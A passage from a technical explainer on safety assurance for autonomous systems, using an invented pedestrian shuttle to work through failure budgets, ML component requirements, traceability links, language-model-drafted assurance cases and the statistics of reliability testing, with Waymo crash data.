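If the detector misses a pedestrian and the brakes also fail, that is one failed encounter, but the sum counts it twice, so any overlap makes the true total smaller than the sum. The total is 8 in 10,000 if the three named parts never fail in the same encounter, and 5 in 10,000 if planning and braking fail only when perception has already failed. The reserve raises the limit to 10 in 10,000, and nobody has to show that the failures are independent.

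This applies to rates but not to confidence. If the developer shows each of the three rates with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one result is wrong could be as high as 15 per cent, so each rate needs to be shown with higher confidence than the overall claim.

Independence matters when one part backs up another. Suppose the shuttle has two detectors, each of which misses 2 pedestrians in 100. If their misses are independent, both detectors will miss the same pedestrian 4 times in 10,000, which fits within perception's share. But if they miss the same people, such as those in dark coats against a dark hedge, the rate is 200 in 10,000. Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components share weaknesses. They ask for different designs, and note that real diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software.

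The developer may have to change how the allowed failures were first divided among the parts, because a bought-in part may turn out not to meet its requirement. If the brake supplier can't show a failure rate better than 2 in 10,000, for example, the developer can draw on the reserve, give another part a smaller share or change the design. Hawkins and colleagues accept such changes as long as the developer can still trace every new requirement back to the safe operating concept.

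### Requirements for a learned component

A machine learning engineer still cannot train a detector towards a share of 5 in 10,000 encounters, because the detector works on single camera images. AMLAS covers how to translate such a target into requirements for the detector. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must detect stop signs.

They start with the number of signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing by the number of signs it will meet on the way gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many images (frames) of each sign as the car approaches, so the engineers also work out how many frames the rest of the software needs in order to respond. The result is three requirements for the detector:

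- **SR1:** It correctly detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists is below 1 per cent in each frame.
- **SR3:** It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These figures make sense only in the context of the whole car. At 30 frames a second, a detector could report a false sign about once every 3.3 seconds and still satisfy SR2. The decision software must therefore brake only after the detector reports the same sign in several frames.

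In AMLAS's second stage, the engineers restate SR1 to SR3 as measures they can apply to a model. The performance requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes match the signs.

A detector can meet MLR1 and still fail SR1. Suppose it finds 92 per cent of the signs within 80 metres, draws every box exactly and raises no false alarms. It would score about 0.92, which passes MLR1 but fails SR1 because SR1 requires 95 per cent. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold is rarely enough, and they require the developer to justify the chosen threshold by showing that any detector meeting it also satisfies SR1 to SR3. This is why the AMLAS pattern has one claim that the model meets its requirements and another that those requirements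 are the right ones.

The robustness requirement, MLR2, requires the same score to hold as conditions vary. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developer needs training and test images for every one that can occur. The shuttle is limited to dry weather and daylight, so if the same list applied to it, removing rain and darkness would leave 288 combinations.

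AMLAS treats the data as a form of specification, so the developer also writes requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance between classes. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that do not apply there. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. During verification, the team increases simulated fog until the model no longer meets MLR1. The robustness claim then holds only if real fog on the route stays below that level.

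The share of single frames in which the shuttle's detector finds a pedestrian is not enough to show how often it will miss one for a whole encounter, because misses in successive frames are not independent. Someone in a dark coat against a dark hedge is nearly as hard to see in the tenth frame as in the first. Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second and captures about 10 frames as a pedestrian goes from 22 metres away to 15. If misses were independent, a detector that found the pedestrian in only 60 per cent of frames would miss all ten about once in 10,000 encounters, well within the 5 in 10,000 allotted to perception. The real rate could be higher. The developer should therefore keep a requirement for whole encounters, that no more than 5 pedestrians in 10,000 go undetected until 15 metres, and use the single-frame score only as an aid to training.

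### Checking the requirements themselves

A developer also has to show that the requirements are good ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), known as the Adelard templates and written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, includes a template for arguing that requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements are, among other things, unambiguous, feasible and testable. A set of requirements is complete if it addresses every applicable safety issue, including the law and phases such as maintenance and disposal. The set is valid if meeting it would make the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, a British test that requires a developer to adopt every further practicable safeguard.

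A set of requirements can pass one of these checks and fail another. The shuttle's 15-metre figure is precise and testable, but if the developer assumed that people cross only at marked crossings, the requirements would be invalid on a street where people cross anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues give this assumption as an example of what reviewers should look for.

When Bloomfield and colleagues apply the template to a learned component, they treat the training data and learning settings as the source of most of its detailed functional requirements. To be well-defined, the data must have correct labels. For example, the box around a car should not cut off the bumper or include a wide strip of road. The data must also represent the conditions the system will work in. Completeness means covering every way the component could contribute to a hazard. For validity, the developer must express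 tolerable risk as a performance figure that the component can meet. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it is difficult to convert a score on a data set into a probability of failure.

A separate template for a learned sensor bases confidence on real and simulated trials and on the process the developer used to build and check the sensor. Another template adds a simpler safety monitor, whose guards check for signs that the sensor has failed or is outside its intended environment. A shuttle developer who can't get the detector's misses down to 5 in 10,000 might use such a monitor to catch some of the pedestrians the detector misses, provided that the monitor doesn't miss the same ones.

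### Where machine learning strains the old principles

The chain from hazard to requirement is older than machine learning. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, identify principles common to software safety standards in different industries and describe them as the unchanging core of any software safety justification. The principles tell developers to:

- define requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards
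- preserve the intent of those requirements as they become more detailed
- show that the software satisfies them
- identify and control hazardous behaviour of the software.

Under a fifth principle, developers' confidence that they have met the other four should match the risk. In his retelling of the principles, the safety engineer Simon Di Nucci (2025) explains that they are called "4+1" because the fifth affects how developers apply the rest.

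Machine learning has little effect on the principle about defining requirements, since a missed pedestrian is equally dangerous however the detector was made. Preserving the intent of those requirements is much harder. *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software* points out that developers could train the same generic neural network software to perform two very different functions, so one can learn little from the code about what it will do. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that, as a result, a developer can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the network that meet it. They suggest compensating with more testing or narrower requirements.

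Showing that the software satisfies its requirements also becomes harder, because tests cover only a sample of possible images and mathematical proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. Engineers also cannot read through a trained network to look for hazardous behaviour. Simon Burton, a professor at the University of York, argues in the university's *Spotlight profile professor Simon Burton* that AI technologies are often hard to analyse as rigorously as engineers have analysed safety-critical software, which makes any safety argument much more uncertain. He still expects AI to enter safety-critical systems gradually, because structured methods for dealing with the problem are improving.

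### The hazard that nobody listed

All these requirements, like the claims in the GSN example, depend on a complete list of hazards. Applying AMLAS can't reveal a missing hazard, because its argument rests on the explicit assumption that earlier analysis identified the right system requirements.

Suppose people on Route A learn that the shuttle always stops for them and begin to step out 8 metres in front of it. The shuttle hits someone, even though no component has failed and the detector still meets its requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues ask developers to consider how people might change their behaviour around an autonomous system, but somebody still has to think of this particular change.

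Under SACE, independent reviewers check the list of hazardous scenarios for omissions. Developers can also use simulation to look for missing scenarios and compare their operating scenarios with records from systems in use. Because some scenarios will still be missing, Hawkins and colleagues also ask for robust designs, with varied components and monitors that can cope with some unexpected events. These monitors are limited too, because someone must decide in advance which behaviour they should treat as abnormal.

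Stage 6 adds a search for hazards in the design itself, because a system may meet all its requirements and still do something hazardous. Analysts work through prompts such as "less", "part of", "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible", and ask what each would mean for a given component. For the shuttle's detector, "part of" might lead them to consider a case where it detects a parent but misses the pushchair. In one of SACE's examples, a shuttle uses cameras to measure its distance from the footpath, but they work badly in strong, low sunlight, so it may drive too close to pedestrians. Analysts could not have identified this problem before the cameras were chosen. The developer can then change the design, restrict operation or add a requirement. After a design change, the developer must repeat the analysis in case the change has created a new hazard.

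*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes two standards that also help with this, UL 4600 and ISO 21448. Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, an American company with experience of writing UL 4600, so they are not neutral about its merits. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. Under this standard, developers look for "triggering conditions", the situations in which an algorithm fails to control a hazard as intended, such as low sun on a camera. They also set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. Wagner and Carlan note that what counts as unreasonable depends on the organisation's own appetite for risk.

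UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles published in 2020, contains prompts in the form "Have you considered this?" The prompts draw on the experience of other engineers, who may have met hazards that a new developer would miss. The standard also calls for feedback after release, including performance indicators, so that incidents lead to new hazard analysis and requirements. But the prompts cover only hazards that somebody has already thought of, and feedback may come only after someone has been injured. The standard gives developers no way to count the hazards still missing from their list.

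The shuttle's reserve of 2 failures in 10,000 encounters leaves some room for unidentified hazards, but the developer has no evidence that it is large enough. Tests of the whole shuttle help, because they count every failure to yield, whatever its cause. But a hazard that arises once in 100,000 encounters has a 97 per cent chance of never appearing in a test of 3,000. Such a hazard would also fit easily within the reserve, which counts failures regardless of severity. If each occurrence killed a pedestrian, a shuttle with 200 encounters a day would cause a death about every 500 days and still satisfy its claim. The developer therefore needs a separate, much stricter limit on fatal failures.

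## How each piece of evidence is traced to a requirement

The shuttle's developer now has a requirement for the perception software, that no more than 5 pedestrians in 10,000 go undetected until 15 metres, and will soon have a folder of test reports. An assessor who opens the folder needs to know which reports bear on that requirement, and whether they describe the software that will carry passengers. Developers record this in trace links, which are stored connections between two items, such as a requirement and a test result. One of the shuttle's might look like this, with invented details:

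```
Requirement    PER-03, issue 2: at most 5 in 10,000 pedestrians undetected until 15 m
Evidence       Test report TR-118, issue 1
Tested item    Perception software 4.2.0, build 7731
Configuration  Camera model B, detection threshold 0.6
Method         Track test with mannequins, dry road, daylight
Result         0 misses in 800 encounters
Date           14 September 2026
```

Each line helps a reader avoid a particular mistake. Results from release 4.1 don't automatically apply to 4.2, and the same release may behave differently with another camera or detection threshold. The method line shows that the "pedestrians" were mannequins. The date lets a reader check whether anyone moved the camera after the test. Requirements need issue numbers too. If issue 1 of PER-03 required detection at 12 metres and issue 2 requires 15, a link to "PER-03" alone makes a test against issue 1 look like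 evidence for detection at 15 metres.

Links must work in both directions because each direction exposes a different gap. Tracing from requirements to evidence, the developer might find that nobody has tested the 15 km/h limit beside parked vehicles. Tracing from evidence to requirements, the developer might find a report on night driving that supports no requirement, because the shuttle runs only in daylight. That report could be harmless wasted effort, or it could mean that somebody has built a night mode that no requirement mentions and no hazard analysis covers.

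### Aviation's two-way rule

Aviation has the most established version of this practice. Its software standard DO-178C dates from 2011 and replaced a 1992 edition. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how it works. The standard has five levels of rigour, from A to E, and level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. At that level, developers must maintain links through four layers:

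```
system requirements
  <-> high-level software requirements
    <-> low-level software requirements
      <-> source code
```

Every system requirement must trace to code and test cases, and every piece of code must trace back to a system requirement. Code that traces back to no requirement is "extraneous", and the certifier records it as a problem even if it works. Without a requirement, nobody has a basis for deciding what the code should do or how to test it.

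DO-178C also requires evidence to support the particular objective for which the developer cites it, agree with the project's other records, and pass review by someone who didn't produce it. Zietsman stresses the standard's distinction between evidence that is present and evidence that is adequate. The shuttle's link to TR-118 is correct in every field, but the evidence is not enough for PER-03, because a detector that missed 10 pedestrians in 10,000, twice the limit, would still have a 45 per cent chance of getting through 800 encounters without a miss.

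Zietsman's account is second-hand, and he uses it to promote his own framework for checking the written instructions given to AI systems. He does acknowledge the aviation model's limits, quoting a report for the European aviation regulator which found that in machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A standard now in development, ED-324, therefore shifts the emphasis from tracing code to tracing the origins of data and models. For the shuttle's detector, the developer would record which training run produced the model, which version of the images went into it, and which data requirements those images met. These records make the detector's history traceable, but developers still can't search backwards for extraneous code because they can't link requirements to particular parts of the network.

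### Links that software can read

A spreadsheet of links is fine for a small project, but someone has to keep checking it. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), the Object Management Group's standard for storing assurance cases as data, can represent cases drawn in either GSN or CAE. Yan and colleagues explain that SACM connects evidence to a claim through a relationship called "Asserted Evidence", with the evidence as its source and the claim as its target.

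Once the links between evidence and claims are recorded, a program can list every claim that has no evidence and every item of evidence that has no claim, but it can't assess the quality of the evidence. The links are aptly called "asserted" because they record only that someone has offered the evidence in support of the claim.

### From a sentence to a checked result

Yan and colleagues at the University of York have automated much of the work of getting from a requirement to its evidence. Engineers who use mathematical verification usually run it separately from the safety case and cite the result there. If the design changes, nothing prompts them to run the verification again, so the case may still cite a result about the old design.

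In the York method, engineers model the robot's control software in RoboChart, a language in which each diagram has an exact mathematical meaning. Three existing tools then check the model. FDR compares the sequences of events the model can produce with those a specification allows. PRISM calculates probabilities, and Isabelle helps construct mathematical proofs.

One of the paper's examples is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. Its battery holds 20 units, and each move uses one. At the charging station, Office 0, the battery gains 4 units per step. The overall requirement is that the robot delivers the mail, which it can't do if its battery runs out on the way. One of the resulting software requirements, SR1_1_1, is that with this battery capacity and charging rate, the chance of the battery running out must be below 0.5 at each of the eight offices, taken separately.

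The safety case already contains a claim, VR1_1_1, that model checking has verified this requirement. A placeholder labelled "result 1" is beneath the claim. Replacing the placeholder takes four steps.

**1. Fill in the template.** An engineer rewrites the requirement in a tool called Kapture, using a form with fixed slots. In simplified notation, where *p* is the robot's position and *c* its remaining charge, the entry is:

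```
When     batteryCapacity = 20, chargeStep = 4, x = each of 1 to 8
Until    finally (p = x and c = 0)
Shall    probability < 0.5

Backwards traceability: SR1_1_1
Forwards traceability:  VR1_1_1
```

"Finally" means "at some point". The last two lines are the trace links, one to the requirement and the other to the claim that the result will support. This is the only step the engineer must do by hand.

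**2. Generate the assertion.** Software recognises from the entry that the requirement concerns a probability. It picks the matching template and copies the values across. The result is a formal assertion, a statement precise enough for a tool to check. In standard notation it is:

P<0.5 [ F (p = x ∧ c = 0) ], for x = 1, 2, …, 8

The assertion's name includes the requirement's identifier, so a reader can trace it back.

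**3. Model checking.** PRISM builds a version of the model with 643,972 states and 1,405,869 transitions between them, then checks the assertion separately for each office. The eight checks took 40 to 44 seconds each, about five and a half minutes in total, and all returned true.

**4. Write the result into the safety case.** A second program reads the requirement's identifier from the title of PRISM's report, finds the Kapture entry, and follows its forward link to VR1_1_1. It combines the eight results into one, which is true only if all eight are true. It then creates an item of evidence and replaces the placeholder in VR1_1_1's Asserted Evidence relationship with it.

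If even one office had failed, the program would still have recorded the result in the case as a failure. This is good because a safety case that accepted only successes would be misleading. But the entry wouldn't explain the failure, so an engineer would have to open PRISM and look for the sequence of moves that caused it.

The new item of evidence records the method, the claim and the outcome. Yan and colleagues don't list the model's version or the date, so a developer who adopted their method would need to add both.

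### Four robots, twelve requirements

Yan and colleagues tried the method on four systems. The times below are averages over ten runs on a computer with 8 GB of memory and exclude the time spent on checking.

| System | Properties checked | Tool | RoboChart states / transitions | Generating assertions | Writing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | Chance of a flat battery at each office; average moves before the battery runs out; at least one path on which the robot never gets stuck | PRISM | 8 / 11 | 39 ms | 56 ms |
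| High-voltage controller for a painting robot | Voltage follows its setting; setting and control output both go to zero when the 24-volt supply is off; normal operation is reachable | FDR | 7 / 10 | 277 ms | 87 ms |
| Safety monitor for an underwater vehicle | The monitor never deadlocks, meaning that it never reaches a point where it can do nothing more | Isabelle | 5 / 18 | 580 ms | 92 ms |
| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | Requests for images get a response; the planning step is reachable; the planner never deadlocks or loops internally forever | FDR | 25 / 35 | 67 ms | 112 ms |

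The underwater monitor shows why the method needs more than one tool. Its model uses real numbers, which FDR can't handle, but Isabelle proved that the model never deadlocks. The reachability check on the high-voltage controller tests whether its model can enter normal operation. If it couldn't, any requirement about normal operation would hold trivially.

Yan and colleagues report no failed properties, though they don't give individual results for all twelve requirements. To test their generator, they compared its assertions with ones that experts had written by hand for the same models in earlier work. The two versions gave the same pass or fail result in every case, which is reasonable evidence that the generator fills in the templates correctly.

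The automated steps take less than a second, so most of the time goes to engineers' work. In the team's experience, an engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to enter a requirement into Kapture. The method then saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the assertion and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the safety case. On these estimates, an expert who could write the assertions directly would save little or no time on the first run. The method benefits engineers who rerun the same checks after the model changes, or who can't write such assertions at all.

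### What a true result leaves out

All of these results concern models. In the mail robot's model, every move uses exactly one unit of charge, and the robot chooses among its available options with equal probability. A real battery weakens with age, and a real robot may spend half its day going to the post room. The code on the robot may also differ from the model. The developer therefore needs further evidence that the model matches the robot, which none of the four steps produces.

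The template may also fail to capture what the requirement means. The painting robot charges paint particles with high voltage, and a spark could start a fire. One hazard is that the 24-volt supply fails but the controller keeps its old voltage setting. The setting must therefore go to zero when the supply is off. In Kapture, this requirement becomes "When [power off], [setting to zero] shall also be seen".

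FDR checks only the events that the model can produce. It confirms that after the power-off signal, no event other than a repeat of the signal comes before the setting goes to zero. This is weaker than requiring the setting to go to zero, which is how most people would read the assertion. A controller that froze after the signal with its high-voltage setting unchanged would pass, because it would produce no other events. Yan and colleagues note in an appendix that a closely related template does not force the required event to happen, and they plan to add a stricter form of checking that also covers what a system can refuse to do. Until then, the assertion leaves out part of the hazard that the requirement is meant to control.

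A requirement can be translated perfectly and still be too weak to support its claim. SR1_1_1 limits the chance of a flat battery at each office to less than 0.5. If the robot were certain to run out of power at one of the eight offices, and equally likely to do so at any of them, the probability at each would be 0.125 and all eight checks would pass. The links from claim to requirement to result would be complete, even though the mail would not arrive. The requirement that at least one path keeps the robot from getting stuck doesn't help much, because it would hold even if the robot got stuck on every other path.

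Yan and colleagues claim only "structural completeness", meaning that every linked requirement has a result attached to the right claim. They accept that the completeness of the whole case also depends on whether the claims and requirements are adequate. A reviewer who checks only that every box has a link can miss even structural errors. The template calls for the specification to repeat itself after its first cycle, but in the paper's printed assertion for the voltage setting, it continues as SR1_3_1, a different requirement about the control output, though this may only be a misprint.

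### Missing links in real projects

Automation of this kind depends on links that many projects don't have. Rempel, Mäder and colleagues (2015) examined seven safety-critical software systems in *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability to relevant guidelines*. Their method identifies which kinds of document a safety guideline requires to be linked, then compares those requirements with the links in the project. None of the systems fully conformed to its guideline. The sample is small and more than a decade old. The result also can't show how dangerous the gaps were, because a system could fall short by one link or by hundreds. Still, it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume the links are complete just because a standard requires them.

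Some gaps come from how a project organises its requirements. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) describes how engineers working under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, place high-level functional and safety requirements side by side in a hierarchy, with no explicit links between them. For the shuttle, a functional requirement might set an average speed for the timetable, while a safety requirement limits the speed beside parked vehicles. If the operator tightens the timetable, an engineer who follows the links down from the functional requirement will never reach the speed limit.

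Missing links also make it hard to investigate a project afterwards. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) reports an attempt to study quality at a company by comparing material from different phases of development. The researchers had to give up because the material wasn't linked. The paper doesn't present the company as a developer of safety-critical systems, so the company's standards may have been looser. It advises companies to choose the links they need instead of linking everything, to give particular weight to links between requirements and tests, and to manage links as carefully as the documents they connect.

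*Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions* (2023) reports that many projects have incomplete and inaccurate trace links, partly because creating and maintaining them takes a lot of effort and is prone to error. Language models can suggest missing links by comparing the wording of two documents, but many safety-critical fields need a tool that finds nearly all of them.

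Tracing evidence to requirements is difficult because there are so many possible links. If the shuttle project has 200 requirements and 500 test reports, a tool must consider 100,000 pairs. If 500 of those pairs are real links, a tool that finds 95 per cent of them misses 25. If it also wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other pairs, it adds about 1,000 false links, and engineers must sort through nearly 1,500 suggestions to find the 475 real ones.

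### Assurance cases drafted by language models

Language models can also draft the case itself. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for PATROLIoT, a system of sensors and cameras that detects wildfires. The case addresses the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to show that their digital products are secure. PATROLIoT's maker, Catalink, must assess its own compliance, and in small companies the relevant information is often scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records.

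The researchers gave a language model one of the Act's requirements and a short description of the product. The model searched the company's documents, refined its searches, and wrote a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. It produced 70 assurance cases covering seven requirements. The cases concern security, but a safety case would need the same kind of link between a claim and a document.

Ikhwantri and colleagues first counted citations. Of the 356 items of evidence in the 70 cases, 307 (86 per cent) cited a source. These citations referred to 42 distinct source entries, only 22 of which had a recognisable file extension, which suggests that some would be hard for an assessor to locate. The researchers treat the 49 items without a source as a useful sign of gaps in the company's documentation. They may be, but the model may also have missed an existing document or written an item that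 nothing supports, so someone has to check them.

The researchers also trained a smaller language model to judge whether one piece of text supports another. They made the training examples from the generated cases, pairing text with either a claim it supported or one it did not directly support, such as an unrelated claim from the same level of the tree. They then tested the checker on real records from an independent auditor, using three requirements it hadn't seen in training, and it was right 88 per cent of the time. In a version of the test that included intermediate steps, a checker trained on the generated cases scored 83 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for one trained on examples from a language model without access to the company's documents.

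The 88 per cent figure represents 21 correct answers on only 24 pairs of text, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 97 per cent. The training examples also give little reason to expect the checker to catch subtle errors. Recognising that a note on password storage doesn't support a claim about software updates is fairly easy. The hard cases in a safety argument are more like a dry-road braking test cited as evidence for a claim about wet roads.

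PATROLIoT's product owner, who is also a co-author, reviewed a sample of the checker's answers. In the version that scored 88 per cent, the product owner judged only 42 per cent of the sampled answers technically correct. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because the sample was small and the product owner could answer "unsure", but the gap is a reason to be careful with the higher figure.

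More importantly, the checker compares text with text. Ikhwantri and colleagues state plainly that they do not verify the evidence itself. Suppose a design document says that the device encrypts all its traffic, and the generated claim says the same. The checker should find that the document supports the claim. If the company shipped the device with encryption switched off, the result would be the same. A drafting tool like this could save a small company a lot of searching, but an engineer still has to compare the documents with the product. (How well language models review finished cases is a separate question, which belongs with the work of assessors.)

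### Writing down what a record can't show

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes recording each piece of evidence together with its limits. The paper covers AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence when they use tools, exchange messages and ask people for approval. After an incident, their operators may need to reconstruct what happened from the logs, but an unaltered log entry can still be false, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer had authority.

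Brömme therefore divides each evidence claim into six parts. His worked example is the record of a human analyst approving an agent's action. The same form would suit the shuttle, as the invented entries in the right-hand column show.

| Part | Approval of an agent's action | Shuttle test TR-118 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Approval event ae-0042 | Track test on 14 September 2026 |
| Property | The record is evidence of an approval | Perception software 4.2.0 missed no mannequins in 800 encounters |
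| Mechanism | Signed record, reference to the preceding record, and a digital fingerprint stored with an outside service | Video and software logs, scored by two people |
| Assumptions | The approver's key is valid, recording was active, and the approver's role and the policy are on file | The clocks agree and the test used the release settings |
| Limitation | Does not establish that the approval was authorised, wise or legally sufficient | Does not establish how the software responds to real pedestrians |
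| Threat scope | Someone later denies or alters the approval | Someone later disputes or edits the result |

The limitation line is the most useful addition. An ordinary trace link records that TR-118 supports PER-03. Brömme's form also includes, in the same record, that the test used mannequins and that the claim about real pedestrians needs further support. His model is proposed in a single-author preprint and has not been tried in a working system. It has no rules yet for combining claims or resolving conflicts between them.

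He also addresses events that never reached the log, which links alone cannot reveal. He suggests measuring coverage as:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of events that should have produced a record, and M is the number that have at least one validated record. If the shuttle's plan called for 800 encounters on the track and the log contains 784, coverage is 98 per cent. The 16 missing encounters could still include every failure if the logging software crashed whenever the shuttle braked too late.

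Brömme requires N to come from an independent source, such as the test plan. If the developer took N from the log, coverage would be 100 per cent however many encounters were missing from the log.

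## How much evidence a limited claim needs

Test report TR-118 records no misses in 800 encounters, which is too few to support a limit of 5 in 10,000. A short calculation gives the number that would be enough. If the true failure rate is *p*, one encounter goes well with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent encounters all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The developer wants *n* to be so large that a system with a failure rate at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a failure:

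```
(1 - p)^n <= 0.05,   so   n >= ln 0.05 / ln(1 - p)
```

For a limit of 1 in 10, the right-hand side is 28.4, so 29 trials without a failure are enough. For the shuttle's limit of 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. By the same formula, the 800 encounters in TR-118 support a limit of about 37 in 10,000.

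If the shuttle fails once, the developer has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none, and the requirement rises to 4,742 encounters.

| Claimed limit | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the shuttle claim) | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 2,000 (requirement PER-03) | 5,990 | 9,486 |

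At 200 crossings a day, a shuttle with an attendant aboard could collect 2,995 encounters in 15 days of dry, daylight running. The companion claim, about stopping when it rains, allows 1 failure in 100 and needs only 299 trials, but each trial requires a separate start of rain. If rain begins on Route A once every two days, collecting 299 starts would take about 20 months. The developer would probably use sprinklers on a test track instead, and would then have to argue that they simulate rain closely enough.

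The figures in the table are for a number of trials chosen in advance. Suppose the developer plans 2,995 encounters, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 4,742. A shuttle with a failure rate exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing is 7.6 per cent instead of 5.

Shuttles that are safer than the claim requires can also fail the test. One that fails in 1 encounter in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. A developer who wants to pass on the first attempt therefore needs a shuttle that fails far less often than the claim permits.

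### When a long test proves little

The formula assumes independent encounters, and track tests can easily break this assumption. Suppose the developer stages 30 different crossings and repeats each one 100 times. If the software nearly always responds to the same crossing in the same way, the 3,000 results contain little more information than 30 would, and 30 successes support a limit of only about 1 in 10. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption of independence and finds that each failure increases the testing needed, and that consecutive failures increase it further.

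The test encounters must also come from the claimed conditions, in the same proportions as in service. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) makes this explicit by describing an operating environment as a probability distribution over scenarios rather than a plain list, so that the description includes how often each one occurs. Suppose the shuttle fails 1 time in 200 at the crossing beside the school and never anywhere else. If that crossing supplies 2 per cent of the test encounters, the failure rate in the test is 1 in 10,000, and the shuttle will probably pass. If the crossing supplies 40 per cent of encounters in service, the failure rate in service is 1 in 500, twice the limit.

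Finally, every encounter must involve the same release. If the developer fixes a fault after encounter 1,500 and keeps counting, the total combines results from two versions, only one of which will carry passengers.

### Harms too rare to test for

For deaths, the same formula gives distances that no ordinary test programme can cover. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this point about self-driving cars in a 2016 RAND Corporation study. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) rework the calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.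 Showing that the car is 20 per cent better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, because the two rates are so close.

Fleets have since grown to a size that seemed unlikely in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But the 275-million-mile requirement applies only if nobody dies, and a single fatality raises it to about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software many times while driving those miles.

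A single shuttle cannot reach such numbers. Suppose the developer sets a limit of one fatal failure in 10 million encounters. At 200 encounters a day, this limit allows one death in 137 years, and the developer would need 410 years without a fatal failure to support the claim. Showing that an event happens less than once in a given period always takes about three such periods without the event.

### What Waymo's crash record supports

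Less severe crashes happen often enough to be counted. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares the crash rates of its driverless vehicles with a human benchmark and updates the figures regularly. The data up to June 2026 cover driverless miles in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). Waymo's vehicles were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent below the benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower than the benchmark.

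Waymo plots 95 per cent intervals for these rates, calculated with an exact method for counts of rare events. The injury rate implies about 182 crashes, for which the same method gives a range of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. If the benchmark is treated as fixed, that is a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent. The result for serious injuries is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent.

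The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

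The benchmark must also use the same unit as the fleet's crash rate. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it must compare its rate with the crashed-vehicle rate. Using the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

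The difference from human drivers varies greatly between types of crash. The table gives the main types of crash with a reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
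| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, by 48 per cent. One explanation is that a Waymo vehicle has limited control over the driver behind it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of others 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

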